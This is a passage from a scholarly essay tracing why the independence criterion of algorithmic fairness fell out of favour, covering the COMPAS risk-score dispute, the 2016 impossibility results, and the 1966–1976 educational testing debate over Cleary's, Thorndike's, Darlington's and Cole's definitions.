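If separation and sufficiency share many of these faults, the case against independence may be weaker than is often assumed, as Räz concluded in 2021. He also argued that independence plays a distinctive role in fairness and discussed how to balance it against other considerations.

In *Gerrymandering Individual Fairness*, Räz (2023) reports that one of the earlier paper's main points was that people can "gerrymander" separation and sufficiency as well as independence. Gerrymandering a criterion means changing a system's predictions without affecting how it scores on that criterion, while making it less fair by some other measure. For example, an employer could hire the weakest of the qualified applicants from one group without changing the rates that separation compares. Räz adds that gerrymandering need not be deliberate, since someone may change a system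 for an unrelated reason and harm one group without noticing.

The 2023 paper extends the point to individual fairness, which Dwork and her colleagues had proposed partly because independence was easy to gerrymander. Individual fairness limits how differently a system may treat two similar people, but doesn't stop it from treating them more alike. Suppose a college scores applicants between 0 and 1, and one group has unusually many applicants between 0.4 and 0.5. The college could lower all of those scores to 0.4, provided no two applicants end up further apart than before. If it admits everyone above 0.45, applicants from every group who originally scored between 0.45 and 0.5 lose their places, but the overrepresented group loses the most.

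Much also depends on which characteristics the college uses to decide which applicants are similar. Räz argues that if it considers enough of them, no two applicants need count as similar, and the college can treat each one as it likes.

Räz's reply works well against the three examples of 2012. If critics reject independence because a malicious firm can get round it, they should reject the other criteria for the same reason, including the one the 2012 paper recommends. The reply answers Hardt and colleagues less completely, because independence leaves a firm more freedom over yes/no decisions than separation does. The reply also doesn't address the perfect-predictor objection, which is that independence forbids too much rather than too little.

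The paper's stated aims are to test arguments, not to explain how they arose, so it supports the target claim only indirectly. If weak arguments persuaded many people, something other than their strength must have helped, and timing is one possibility among several.

### Coins and rooms

In *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, the philosopher Brian Hedden (2021) looked for a situation so plainly fair that any criterion it violated could not be a requirement of fairness. He imagined giving people biased coins at random and then assigning them to two rooms. Each coin is labelled with its true chance of landing heads. An algorithm reads the label, uses the number as a risk score, and predicts heads if it is above 0.5.

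In room A, 12 people have coins labelled 0.75 and 8 have coins labelled 0.125. In room B, 10 people have coins labelled 0.6 and 10 have coins labelled 0.4. If the coins land heads at the rates on their labels, the results are as follows.

| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| People whose coins land heads | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| People predicted to get heads | 12 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Of those who get heads, predicted heads | 90% | 60% |
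| Of those who get tails, predicted heads | 30% | 40% |
| Of those predicted heads, get heads | 75% | 60% |
| Of those predicted tails, get heads | 12.5% | 40% |

The yes/no predictions violate independence, separation and sufficiency, even though the two rooms have the same base rate. The algorithm uses the best possible evidence, does not use anyone's room, and applies the same standard to everybody. Hedden concludes that none of the criteria it violates is necessary for fairness. This rules out all of the eleven criteria he considers except calibration within groups, which the algorithm satisfies because the scores on the labels are accurate in both rooms.

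The rates differ because people in room A are easier to predict. Whether a decision-maker uses the same standard for everyone depends on how they treat people near the cutoff, but selection rates and error rates also depend on how many people are far from it. Economists call this problem "infra-marginality". Corbett-Davies and Goel criticise both independence and equal error rates on this ground.

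Hedden's argument has limits, which he mostly acknowledges. The people in his example haven't been oppressed for being in a particular room, and a room doesn't affect which coin somebody gets. He replies that one counterexample is enough to show that a criterion isn't necessary. Someone could answer that independence is required only for groups with a history of unjust treatment, in which case the example has little bearing on it. Hedden also allows that a violation may be evidence of unfairness, and he thinks that calibration is probably not enough to make an algorithm fair.

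Calibration can also require scores to depend on group membership, which many people dislike. Suppose the coins have no labels, but everyone in room A has a coin with a 0.1 chance of heads and everyone in room B has one with a 0.3 chance. Calibrated scores must then depend on which room a person is in. Hedden is inclined to accept this and give up the rule that algorithms should ignore group membership.

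The coin example undermines independence and separation equally, yet Hedden describes only independence as "widely rejected". He says this is because a perfect predictor would violate independence when base rates differ. If he is right, people reject independence mainly because of the one objection that does not apply to its rivals.

### Which objections timing could explain

The table shows how each objection applies to the three criteria and, in the last column, whether timing could explain why critics directed it at independence.

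| Objection | Independence | Separation | Sufficiency | Could timing explain it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A firm can mistreat subgroups | Applies | Applies | Applies | Yes |
| A firm can choose the weakest qualified people | Applies | Applies | Applies | Yes |
| A firm can choose qualified people from one group and unqualified people from another | Applies | Does not apply | Applies to scores, not to yes/no decisions | Only in part |
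| Predictions become less useful | Applies | Applies when predictions are imperfect | Applies to yes/no decisions, rarely to scores | Only in part |
| A plainly fair algorithm can violate it | Applies | Applies | Applies to yes/no decisions, not to calibrated scores | Only in part |
| It forbids a perfect predictor | Applies if base rates differ | Does not apply | Does not apply | No |

Timing is most convincing as an explanation of the 2012 criticism. The subset targeting objection applies to any comparison of group averages, and independence was the only such comparison that Dwork and her colleagues discussed. If they had considered separation, they could have made nearly the same objection to it.

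People seem to have kept counting general objections of this kind against independence even after other criteria became familiar. In 2020, Foulds and Pan compiled a list of arguments against independence, using a definition of parity that excludes equal error rates. But one passage they quote says that "statistical definitions of fairness" promise little to individuals, which is a complaint about all three criteria. Another, from Corbett-Davies and Goel, is explicitly about differences in error rates. Foulds and Pan were defending independence, so they had no reason to exaggerate the case against it.

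The 2016 criticism is harder to attribute to timing. Hardt and colleagues compared independence with separation, which restricts yes/no decisions more tightly and allows a perfect predictor. Timing may explain why they discussed the drawbacks of independence at length and those of separation only briefly, but it does not explain why the perfect-predictor objection applies to independence and not to separation.

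Hardt and colleagues also drew selectively on the earlier paper. Their introduction and review of related work cite it for the flaws of independence and for the idea of treating similar people similarly. They don't mention its example of an advertiser who drives away a minority, although that example counts against their own criterion and in favour of independence, which they were replacing.

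## How the COMPAS dispute moved attention to error rates and calibration

Hardt's group had already begun to argue for comparing error rates when a public dispute over COMPAS made both error rates and calibration widely known. American courts use COMPAS scores to estimate whether a defendant will commit another crime. The dispute began in May 2016, and by October researchers had proved that the two sides' preferred fairness tests conflict. Hardly anyone on either side had asked for independence.

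### ProPublica's figures

On 23 May 2016, ProPublica's *Machine Bias* reported that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. COMPAS scores defendants from 1 to 10 based on 137 questions, none about race. Northpointe, the company that sold it, labelled scores of 1 to 4 low risk, 5 to 7 medium risk and 8 to 10 high risk.

ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes how the reporters obtained scores from Broward County, Florida, for 2013 and 2014, matched them to court and jail records, and counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending. They combined the medium and high categories into "higher risk". The first three rows below are calculated from their counts, and the other rows are figures they published.

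| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Reoffended (base rate) | 51% | 39% |
| Rated higher risk | 59% | 35% |
| Of those who did not reoffend, rated higher risk (false positive rate) | 45% | 23% |
| Of those who reoffended, rated low risk (false negative rate) | 28% | 48% |
| Of those rated higher risk, reoffended (predictive value) | 63% | 59% |

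The main table in the news story showed only the false positive and false negative rates, but COMPAS also failed independence by 24 percentage points, a wider gap than in either error rate. The reporters had started with independence, comparing the distributions of Black and white defendants' scores, but decided that this comparison ignored too many other differences between the groups. Before finally turning to error rates, they then used a regression to adjust for age, sex, criminal history and later reoffending, and found that Black defendants were still 45% more likely to get a higher rating.

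ProPublica took the error-rate comparison from a 2006 study by Kevin Whiteacre of the Salvation Army, which examined a different risk score for 532 men on a work-release programme. Whiteacre found that the score wrongly classified 42.7% of African Americans as high risk, against 27.7% of white men. In its account of earlier work, ProPublica discusses similar studies of risk scores but no fairness papers from computer science.

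### Northpointe's reply

Northpointe's *Response to ProPublica* "unequivocally" rejected the conclusion of racial bias. The company's defence rested on the last row of the table, which shows that people rated higher risk reoffended at similar rates in both groups, so a judge could read the rating the same way for everyone. Anthony Flores, Kristin Bechtel and Christopher Lowenkamp made the related defence that COMPAS was calibrated. Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues later reanalysed the data in *A computer program used for bail and sentencing decisions was labeled biased* (2016) and found that among defendants with a score of seven, 60% of white people and 61% of Black people reoffended.

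ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* answers the company's objections one at a time. One objection was that the reporters had presented "model errors" as "target population errors". A model error rate is calculated among people with the same outcome, so the 45% in the table means that 45% of the Black defendants who didn't reoffend had been rated higher risk. A target population error rate is calculated among people with the same rating. Of the Black defendants rated higher risk, 37% did not reoffend, compared with 41% of the white defendants rated higher risk, so COMPAS did slightly worse for white people on this measure. ProPublica denied confusing the two, but its news story had labelled the 45% "Labeled Higher Risk, But Didn't Re-Offend", which a reader could easily mistake for a target population error rate.

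Northpointe also said that ProPublica had ignored the difference in base rates. The reporters answered partly with likelihood ratios (the true positive rate divided by the false positive rate), which were 1.61 for Black defendants and 2.23 for white defendants. They took this to mean that a white defendant with a higher rating was more likely to reoffend than a Black defendant with one. But in their own table, 59% of white defendants with a higher rating reoffended, compared with 63% of Black defendants with one.

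A likelihood ratio measures only how much a rating changes the odds. A higher rating raised the odds that a white defendant would reoffend from about 0.65 to 1.45, and the odds for a Black defendant from 1.06 to 1.70. The rating changed the odds more for white defendants, but their odds remained lower because they started from a lower base rate. Base rates, predictive values and error rates are therefore related, and papers published that autumn worked out how.

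### Chouldechova's equation

Chouldechova (2016), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, derived a formula for the false positive rate (FPR) from a group's base rate p, the predictive value (PPV) and the false negative rate (FNR):

1. A share p of the group reoffends. The test flags all of these people except the share it misses, so correct flags make up p × (1 − FNR) of the group.
2. For every correct flag there are (1 − PPV) / PPV false ones. If 60% of flags are correct, for example, there are two false flags for every three correct ones.
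3. The false positive rate compares the false flags with the people who don't reoffend, who make up 1 − p of the group.

Putting these together gives

FPR = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × (1 − FNR)

Suppose two groups of 100 people have base rates of 0.5 and 0.4, and the test has a predictive value of 0.6 and a false negative rate of 0.4 in both. In the first group, 50 people reoffend and the test flags 30 of them. Those 30 are 60% of everyone flagged, so the test also flags 20 of the 50 people who don't reoffend, a false positive rate of 0.40. In the second group, the test flags 24 of the 40 people who reoffend and 16 of the 60 who don't, a false positive rate of about 0.27. Nobody can make the false positive rates equal without changing the predictive value or the false negative rate in at least one group.

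Equal predictive values alone don't determine which group has a higher false positive rate. If the test flagged 36 of the 40 reoffenders in the second group, along with 24 other people, both groups would have a predictive value of 0.6 and a false positive rate of 0.40. But the test would miss 40% of reoffenders in the first group and 10% in the second. Among people rated low risk, 40% in the first group would reoffend, compared with 10% in the second. Corbett-Davies and colleagues considered the case in which people with the same rating reoffend at the same rate in both groups, as sufficiency requires. The group with the higher base rate must then have more people rated higher risk and a higher false positive rate.

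Chouldechova also gave a reason to care about the difference in false positive rates. Suppose a court added 12 months to the sentence of everyone rated higher risk. Among people who would not have reoffended, the average sentence would then differ between the groups by 12 months times the difference in false positive rates. With ProPublica's figures, the Black defendants among them would serve about two and a half months more on average than the white defendants.

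Chouldechova started from calibration, which she traced to educational and psychological testing. She doesn't mention independence, and the only computer science work on fairness she cites is a paper by Kleinberg and others on the same conflict. This counts against the idea that attention moved to error rates only because researchers had grown tired of independence.

The revised version, Chouldechova (2017), compares four criteria, including independence under the name "statistical parity". Chouldechova writes that many readers may know this criterion best, and that it suits employment and admissions, but finds it hard to justify for predicting reoffending and drops it. (The revision also corrects an error. The first version treated equal predictive values as a consequence of calibration, but two groups can have different mixes of scores above the threshold, and so different predictive values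 even if each individual score means the same for both.)

### The other papers of that autumn

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a version of the conflict for scores, with no threshold. They considered three conditions:

- calibration within groups;
- the same average score in both groups for people who reoffend;
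- the same average score in both groups for people who don't.

All three can hold only if the groups have equal base rates or prediction is perfect. The reason takes a few lines of algebra. Let y be the average score of people who reoffend and x the average score of those who don't. In a group with calibrated scores, the overall average score equals the base rate:

p = p × y + (1 − p) × x

Rearranging gives p / (1 − p) = x / (1 − y). If x and y are the same for both groups, p must be the same too. The exception is perfect prediction, where x is 0 and y is 1, so the right-hand side is 0 / 0 and doesn't constrain p. Kleinberg and his co-authors also proved that satisfying the conditions even approximately requires nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect prediction.

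They mention independence mainly to set it aside. Their version requires equal average scores for the two groups as a whole, which they say is "often neither feasible nor desirable" in risk assessment. It also conflicts with calibration when base rates differ, since calibrated scores average 0.5 in a group with a base rate of 0.5 and 0.4 in a group with a base rate of 0.4. This conflict is too obvious to be an interesting theorem, whereas the conflict between calibration and equal error rates surprised people.

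By October, the paper by Hardt and colleagues used the terms "model errors" and "target population errors". It cites neither ProPublica nor Northpointe, but Northpointe had used the same terms in its reply, so the dispute had probably reached Hardt and colleagues while they were revising. Their method of correcting a predictor shows how equalising error rates can make flags less accurate. In the example with base rates of 0.5 and 0.4, the test has the same true positive rate in both groups but a lower false positive rate in the second. To equalise the false positive rates, a court could randomly drop 16% of the flags in the second group and randomly flag 24% of its unflagged people. Both groups would then have a true positive rate of 0.60 and a false positive rate of 0.40, but a flag in the second group would be right only 50% of the time, down from 60%.

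According to ProPublica's *Bias in Criminal Risk Scores Is Mathematically Inevitable, Researchers Say*, Chouldechova tried a less artificial correction on the COMPAS data, changing how the scores were interpreted until they were wrong equally often for Black and white defendants. The predictive value then rose from 63% to 69% for Black defendants but stayed at 59% for white defendants, so the same rating no longer implied the same likelihood of reoffending for both groups.

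### Why the case suited these criteria

Several features of the case favoured separation and sufficiency over independence, the most basic being that outcomes were recorded. ProPublica could count arrests over the two years after each assessment, the period used in Northpointe's own guide, so each side could check predictions against a label that the other accepted.

ProPublica also posted its data and calculations online, so people could join the argument without a court's permission or a partnership with Northpointe. Kleinberg's team, Chouldechova and the Stanford group behind the Washington Post article all used the material.

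The two sides had chosen their measures before most of the academics joined the dispute. Kleinberg told ProPublica, "We thought, can we fix it?", meaning that he had hoped to reduce false positives without losing predictive value. His team was trying to reconcile two definitions, one from a news organisation and one from a company. Neither side had asked for equal shares of higher-risk ratings, so a solution didn't have to provide them.

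There was also a substantive reason to prefer error rates to independence. If ProPublica had complained only that COMPAS rated a larger share of Black defendants as higher risk, Northpointe could have answered that police rearrested a larger share of them. That answer is less satisfying to a defendant who was rated higher risk but never rearrested. The equation shows that differing base rates also affect false positive rates, but this was much harder to see in May.

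The COMPAS case drew researchers to separation and sufficiency, but in another respect it was a poor case for criteria that rely on records. Rearrest was an easy label to obtain, but Corbett-Davies and colleagues warned that it may be biased. Fabris, Messina and colleagues (2022) point out in *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* that an algorithm with equal true positive rates on the COMPAS data may therefore be fair only with respect to arrests. This problem is the best justification for independence.

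*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found a further flaw in the data. ProPublica had applied the two-year limit to people who didn't reoffend but not to those who did, which left too many reoffenders in the sample. If the extra reoffenders had similar scores to the other reoffenders, the error rates would hardly change, because each rate is calculated only among people with the same outcome. But the predictive values would be too high, because they depend on the share of reoffenders in the sample.

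### New people and new venues

The dispute brought in people who had not worked on the early methods for satisfying independence. Mullainathan was an economist at Harvard, and Chouldechova taught statistics and public policy at Carnegie Mellon. The Washington Post article had among its authors two doctoral students in computer science, a professor of public policy and a professor of management science.

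In December 2016, ProPublica reported that four groups had independently reached the same conclusion, and discussed the paper by Hardt, Price and Srebro alongside the others. This coverage makes the shift to error rates and calibration look more like a response to ProPublica's original COMPAS report than it was, since the NIPS deadline for Hardt, Price and Srebro's submission was three days before that report appeared.

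The field's own meetings also began before the dispute, with the first workshop on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning (FAT/ML) in 2014. Researchers from that network launched the FAT* conference in 2018, which later became the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT). *Articulation Work and Tinkering for Fairness in Machine Learning* (Fahimi, Russo and colleagues, 2024) describes several venues that followed. Some, such as the conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES), encourage interdisciplinary work, while the Symposium on the Foundations of Responsible Computing focuses mainly on mathematical rigour. The large machine-learning conferences also began to welcome technical papers on fairness.

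By 2016, a small community could already take up a public controversy, and within two years it had its own conference. The dates don't show how much of that growth was due to the COMPAS dispute, because governments, companies and other scandals were also drawing attention to algorithms.

### Shared data and doable research

Once a dataset is familiar, researchers have good reasons to keep using it. Fabris and colleagues examined 558 articles on fairness from 2014 to mid-2021 and found 226 datasets, more than 100 of which appeared only once. The most popular were:

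- the census income records, with 118 uses;
- COMPAS, with 81;
- German Credit, a set of loan records from the 1970s, with 35.

They think these datasets probably became benchmarks because influential early papers and articles used them, which gave other researchers an incentive to test new methods on them. This is close to Pierson's account of increasing returns. Researchers also kept their older habits after the dispute, since the census records on which computer scientists had tested independence were still more popular than COMPAS.

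The German Credit dataset shows how long such habits can outlast their justification. Researchers often use sex as its protected attribute, but the records don't reliably contain it, because a single code covers women who are or have been married as well as single men. A corrected description came out in 2019, but researchers were still extracting "sex" from the data two years later.

Researchers may know about a dataset's problems and use it anyway. *Beyond Incompatibility* (2022) accepts the concerns that Bao and others raise about using COMPAS as a purely technical benchmark. It still includes COMPAS results because readers would want to compare its method with the earlier one it improves on, which had been tested on the same data.

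Simson, Fabris and Kern (2024), in *Lazy Data Practices Harm Fairness Research*, looked at 280 uses of datasets in 142 publications. None of the 36 datasets recorded religion, although every anti-discrimination law and human rights charter they surveyed protects it. Three recorded disability or health, but no experiment used that information to define the groups compared. They argue that researchers tend to study whatever protected attributes are available in the data, and that published work then sets the standard for later work. They also criticise dropping small groups to leave a simple comparison between two. Chouldechova had done this with COMPAS, keeping two of the six racial groups, which covered 85% of the people.

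The interviews by Fahimi and colleagues help explain why such habits last. The researchers spoke to ten senior computer scientists in Europe about what makes fairness research "doable", a term from the sociology of science for projects in which the experiment, the laboratory's resources and the wider world's expectations fit together. The interviewees were often interested in more social and interdisciplinary work, but they also had to win grants, hire staff, obtain data and models, and publish papers that other computer scientists would value. They coped more often by making small adjustments, which the researchers call "tinkering", than by changing direction.

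Neither study counts how often researchers use each fairness criterion, and ten interviews, mostly with people from a single European project, can't represent a field. But the findings suggest why a criterion that anyone can calculate from a standard table of attributes, labels and predictions would spread easily. Independence, separation and sufficiency all have that advantage over individual fairness, which needs a measure of similarity between individuals. Separation and sufficiency need a label, but the benchmark datasets supply one, whether or not it is trustworthy. The habits may therefore explain the preference for statistical criteria in general better than the preference for any one of them.

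### Whether the newer focus was an accident too

Several causes of the 2016 shift had little to do with the merits of the fairness criteria, which is a condition for calling something a historical accident. ProPublica chose Broward County partly because Florida has strong open-records laws. The reporters borrowed their test from a small study of another score. The availability of their data affected who could contribute to the debate, but it has no bearing on whether equal false positive rates are fair.

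The criteria themselves may not have depended on those events. Hardt, Price and Srebro were already working on error rates, and criminologists had applied calibration to a federal risk score, before ProPublica published its report. Without the report, both criteria would probably have reached computer scientists within a few years. The conflict between them is mathematical, so somebody would have noticed it once both were in use. Independence also had more than one origin, since Zemel's group seems to have arrived at it separately from Calders's.

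The dispute probably led people to see fairness as a choice between equal error rates and equal predictive values, and to treat independence as a side issue. A dispute about hiring might have looked quite different, because American enforcement agencies already compared selection rates in hiring, and employers usually can't tell from their records how rejected applicants would have performed. Reporters investigating a hiring program could have calculated selection rates from a list of applicants and hires, but they would have had no reliable way to calculate error rates.

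## Educational testing, where the criteria came in a different order

Testing psychologists were arguing about fairness in hiring and college admissions fifty years before the COMPAS dispute. Between 1966 and 1976 they defined versions of independence, separation and sufficiency, but a criterion related to sufficiency came first, and independence was never the most prominent. If critics simply attack whichever criterion is most prominent, we would expect them to have attacked sufficiency in this field, not independence.

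Hutchinson and Mitchell (2019) traced this history for computer scientists in *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness*. They point out that a test works much like a simple predictive model. The questions are the inputs, and the score, R, is usually a weighted sum of the answers. A college or employer then uses the score to predict an outcome, Y, such as grades or success in a job. The debate started soon after the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which led people to ask whether such tests discriminated on grounds the law now prohibited.

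### Cleary's definition of bias

In *Test Bias*, Cleary (1966) studied whether the SAT, a college entrance test, predicted grades in the same way for Black and white students. Cleary defined bias using a regression line, the straight line that best predicts grades from scores. Suppose the line for all students predicts a grade average of 2.5 for anyone who scores 500. If Black students with that score average 2.8, and the line is also too low for them at other scores, the test is biased against them. If they average 2.2, it is biased in their favour.

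Cleary examined three integrated colleges, identifying students' race partly from class photographs. At the two eastern colleges, the regression lines for Black and white students did not differ significantly. At the third college, in the southwest, they did differ, but the test predicted higher grades for Black students than they earned. Larger studies later found the same overprediction elsewhere.

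This definition is close to sufficiency because it requires that a student's race not help predict their grades once their score is known. It does not restrict how many students of each race are admitted.

The thinking behind it was older. Fifteen years before Cleary, Turnbull (1951) already thought it necessary to argue that unequal averages don't make a test unfair. In *Socio-Economic Status and Predictive Test Scores*, Turnbull argued that a tester should first decide which outcome a test is meant to predict, and then judge any gap between groups' scores by its effect on prediction. Turnbull concluded that the low average scores of "unfavored groups" might be the fault of society or of biology, but were not due to unfairness in the tests.

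### Thorndike's objection

Robert Thorndike criticized Cleary's definition in 1971 because of its effect on selection. In the hiring example, the imperfect test that satisfied sufficiency selected 60 people from the first group, the same number as were qualified, but only 20 from the second, half the number who were qualified.

Thorndike proposed that the ratio of people selected to people who would succeed should be the same in every group. The company could satisfy this rule by hiring 60 people from one group and 40 from the other, or 30 and 20. A perfect predictor always satisfies it.

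Cleary's definition was the leading criterion, and Thorndike, its leading critic, wanted more minority applicants to be selected than it required. But he also rejected the simplest version of independence, which requires groups to have equal mean scores. He wrote that a judgement about fairness must rest on the inferences people draw from a test "rather than on a comparison of mean scores".

### Darlington's four formulas

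Cleary's definition concerned prediction errors and Thorndike's concerned selection rates, which made them hard to compare. In the same year, Richard Darlington expressed both in terms of correlations. Here ρ_AR is the correlation between group and score, ρ_AY between group and outcome, and ρ_RY between score and outcome. Each definition sets how strongly a fair test may correlate with group membership.

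1. Under the first, group membership should tell us nothing further about the outcome once we know the score. In terms of correlations, this means ρ_AY − ρ_AR × ρ_RY = 0, so ρ_AR = ρ_AY / ρ_RY. This is Cleary's definition.
2. Under the second, the score should be related to group membership exactly as strongly as the outcome is, so ρ_AR = ρ_AY. This is Thorndike's.
3. The third reverses the roles in the first. Group membership should tell us nothing further about the score once we know the outcome, so ρ_AR = ρ_AY × ρ_RY.
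4. The fourth requires that the score have no correlation with group membership at all, so ρ_AR = 0.

Darlington graphed these definitions with ρ_AY fixed at 0.2. The table gives the correlation between group and score that each definition requires, for three tests of different quality.

| Definition | Score–outcome correlation 0.5 | Score–outcome correlation 0.8 | Score–outcome correlation 1 | Nearest criterion |
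|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (Cleary) | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.20 | Sufficiency |
| 2 (Thorndike) | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | None |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.20 | Separation |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | Impossible | Independence |

The match with the modern criteria is exact only if the variables follow a normal distribution, because variables can be uncorrelated and still be related in some other way.

For two groups of equal size, a correlation of 0.2 means that their average outcomes differ by about 0.4 standard deviations. With the weakest of the three tests, Cleary's definition, the first, requires a gap in test scores of nearly 0.9 standard deviations, more than twice the gap in outcomes. The third definition allows a gap of only 0.2. As a test gets worse, Cleary's definition therefore accepts a larger gap in scores and the third definition a smaller one. If the test's correlation with the outcome falls below 0.2,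 no score can satisfy Cleary's definition, since ρ_AR would have to exceed 1.

Darlington proved that Cleary's and Thorndike's definitions conflict unless the test predicts perfectly or the outcome is uncorrelated with group membership. Computer scientists found the same two exceptions in 2016, when they proved that calibration conflicts with equal error rates.

When prediction is perfect, the first three definitions agree with one another but not with the fourth. A score that is uncorrelated with group membership can't correlate perfectly with an outcome that is correlated with group membership. When ρ_AY is 0.2, the score's correlation with the outcome can still reach about 0.98, a tiny loss. When ρ_AY is 0.5, the limit is 0.87. This is another form of the perfect-predictor objection to independence, and it follows from Darlington's formulas whether or not anyone remarked on it in 1971.

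According to Hutchinson and Mitchell, Darlington called the fourth definition "starkly simple" and did not dwell on it. Darlington eventually rejected all four definitions and suggested that a college decide openly how much it values admitting members of a particular group. A college that valued this at k points of the outcome would then select as if everyone in that group would perform k points better than predicted.

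### Equal opportunity in 1973

Two years later, Nancy Cole argued in *Bias in Selection* that applicants who would succeed if selected should have the same chance of selection whatever their group, which means equal true positive rates. In 2016, Hardt, Price and Srebro called this criterion "equal opportunity", which is almost the name Cole gave it.

Cole compared the rival rules in several invented cases. In one, based on one of Thorndike's, 100 minority and 400 majority applicants compete for 100 places. About 31% of the minority applicants and 50% of the majority applicants could succeed. The same regression line fits both groups, so the test is unbiased by Cleary's definition.

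| Rule | Minority applicants selected | Majority applicants selected |
|---|---|---|
| Cleary's (highest predicted outcomes) | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Thorndike's | 13.3% | 21.6% |
| Cole's | 16.4% | 20.9% |
| Darlington's, with k = 0.5 | 20% | 20% |

Under Cleary's rule, about a tenth of the minority applicants who could succeed would get a place, compared with more than a third of such applicants in the majority. Cole's rule would give applicants who could succeed a 32% chance in either group.

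The last row satisfies independence, although Cole does not mention this. The selection rates are equal because the bonus of 0.5 happens to match the gap between the groups' average outcomes. Independence here results from a stated value judgement about how much it matters to admit minority applicants, and a different bonus would have given different rates.

In another case, the test predicts less well for the minority, and 15.9% of minority applicants could succeed. Cleary's rule selects none of them. When a test predicts poorly for a group, everyone in it gets a prediction near the group's average, so hardly anyone reaches a high cutoff. Cole's rule selects 17% of them, and the share of all selected applicants who succeed falls from 81% to 75%.

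Cole thought that an institution that couldn't predict well for a group should bear the consequences itself. Hardt and his co-authors defended equalized odds with much the same argument 43 years later.

Other researchers soon described the remaining criteria. Robert Linn described equal predictive values in 1973 without recommending them. In 1976, Nancy Petersen and Melvin Novick considered equal true positive and true negative rates together, which is separation for yes/no decisions. They also considered the matching pair of conditions for sufficiency. They rejected both pairs, partly because they mistakenly thought that equal true positive and true negative rates required equal base rates. The hiring test described earlier, which was right 80% of the time for everyone, is a counterexample.

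Petersen and Novick also argued more broadly that parity between groups was not a workable idea, that rules based on it could endorse the discrimination they were supposed to correct, and that institutions should instead weigh the social value of different outcomes explicitly. Research on formal definitions seems to have stopped almost immediately afterwards. In 2001, Cole called the results of the whole effort "ultimately disappointing", since nobody had found a generally accepted way to decide whether a test was fair.

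### Where independence appeared

Independence came up throughout this debate, but nobody in it argued much for it as a definition of a fair test. *The New Definitions of Test Fairness in Selection* (Flaugher, 1973) presented four models to non-specialists, and independence was not among them. The four were Cole's, Thorndike's, Darlington's and Cleary's, which was already "traditional".

Independence resembles the "quota model" in Cole's paper, in which an institution decides in advance what proportion of the people it selects should come from each group. If those proportions match the groups' shares of applicants, selection rates are equal. Cole left quotas out of the detailed comparison, objecting that they rest on favouritism decided in advance and may overlook the importance of the outcome, so that many of the people selected might fail. Independence wasn't popular at the time, so this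 reason for rejecting it had nothing to do with its popularity.

Independence had more success in practice than in academic journals. In 1981, the US Employment Service began to report each applicant's score as a percentile within the applicant's own ethnic group, a method later called "race-norming". This gives every group the same distribution of scores, so independence holds. The policy started without public debate but was highly controversial by the mid-1980s, and Congress banned it in 1991.

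Something similar happened with individual test questions. In 1984, Educational Testing Service (ETS), where Cleary had worked, settled a lawsuit over a licensing exam for insurance agents in Illinois. It agreed that, of two otherwise suitable questions, it would use the one with the smaller gap between the percentages of Black and white test takers who answered correctly. Its researchers worried that legislators would impose this rule on other tests, where it might remove good questions whose gaps reflected real differences in what the groups knew.

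Testers developed a different method, which compares people of equal ability. Hutchinson and Mitchell trace the underlying definition to Janice Scheuneman, who wrote in 1979 that a question is unbiased if people with the same ability are equally likely to answer it correctly, whatever their group. This has the same form as separation, with ability in place of the recorded outcome. In practice, testers usually estimate ability from the score on the whole test. The method can therefore find a question that is biased relative to the others, but not a bias that affects all of them equally. Testing organisations still use this method.

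### Later statements about group differences

In *Bias in Mental Testing* (1980), the psychologist Arthur Jensen gave the name "egalitarian fallacy" to the idea that an unbiased test would show no differences between the average scores of racial or social groups. The argument for this idea is that groups do not differ in ability, so a test on which they score differently must be biased.

This is not strictly a fallacy, because the conclusion follows if the premise is true. Jensen, whose views on race and intelligence were already notorious, disputed the premise, which Friedler's group later called "we're all equal".

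A hostile review in The New York Review of Books conceded that Jensen was right about bias in the statistical sense, but warned that technical terms often mean something different to statisticians than to everyone else. A test can be unbiased by Cleary's definition and still seem biased, in the ordinary sense, to an applicant whose schooling did not prepare them for it.

The profession's official position is milder than Jensen's but also rejects independence as a requirement. Three professional bodies, including the National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME), jointly issue the main guidelines for American testers, the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* (NCME, *Testing Standards*). Under the 2014 edition, a gap between groups should lead to "heightened scrutiny" for possible bias but does not prove it. American law gives unequal selection rates roughly the same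 role.

NCME's *Misconceptions about Group Differences in Average Test Scores* (2019) quotes this passage in reply to people who had asked the University of California to stop using admissions tests, partly because racial groups score differently on them. NCME attributes the gaps to unequal schools and opportunities, and compares criticism of the tests to "blaming a thermometer for global warming". The comparison works for a test as a measuring instrument, but less well for an admissions policy, which decides who goes to university.

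Testers have since broadened their idea of fairness in another direction. The Center for Assessment's *Evolving Expectations for Fairness in Testing* describes how the definition in the *Standards* expanded between 1999 and 2014, and gives the example of a mathematics test whose difficult wording disadvantages some students. Rodriguez and Thurlow's (2025) chapter on fairness, in *Realizing Fairness Through Accessibility for All Test Takers and for Specific Groups*, treats accessibility as the way to achieve fairness. Neither development brought back equal averages as a criterion for fairness.

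### Which view the comparison supports

The timing view gets one prediction right, in that the first standard definition does seem to attract criticism from people with alternatives to propose. Cleary's definition was the first to become standard, and within seven years Thorndike, Darlington and Cole had all criticised it and proposed alternatives. The critics of independence in computer science did the same.

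But this criticism did not ruin the reputation of Cleary's definition. Testers still compare regression lines to look for bias, and many regard the definition as a classic. The target claim would lead us to expect the criterion that led the field and was attacked first to have the bad reputation. Yet Cleary's definition kept its standing, while testers dismissed equal averages or equal selection rates, which had never led the field, in a sentence or two. Turnbull, Thorndike, Cole and Jensen disagreed about a great deal, including whether colleges should admit more minority students than test scores alone would justify, but all rejected this criterion as the definition of fairness, usually because it ignores how people go on to perform. That fits the defects view better than the timing view.

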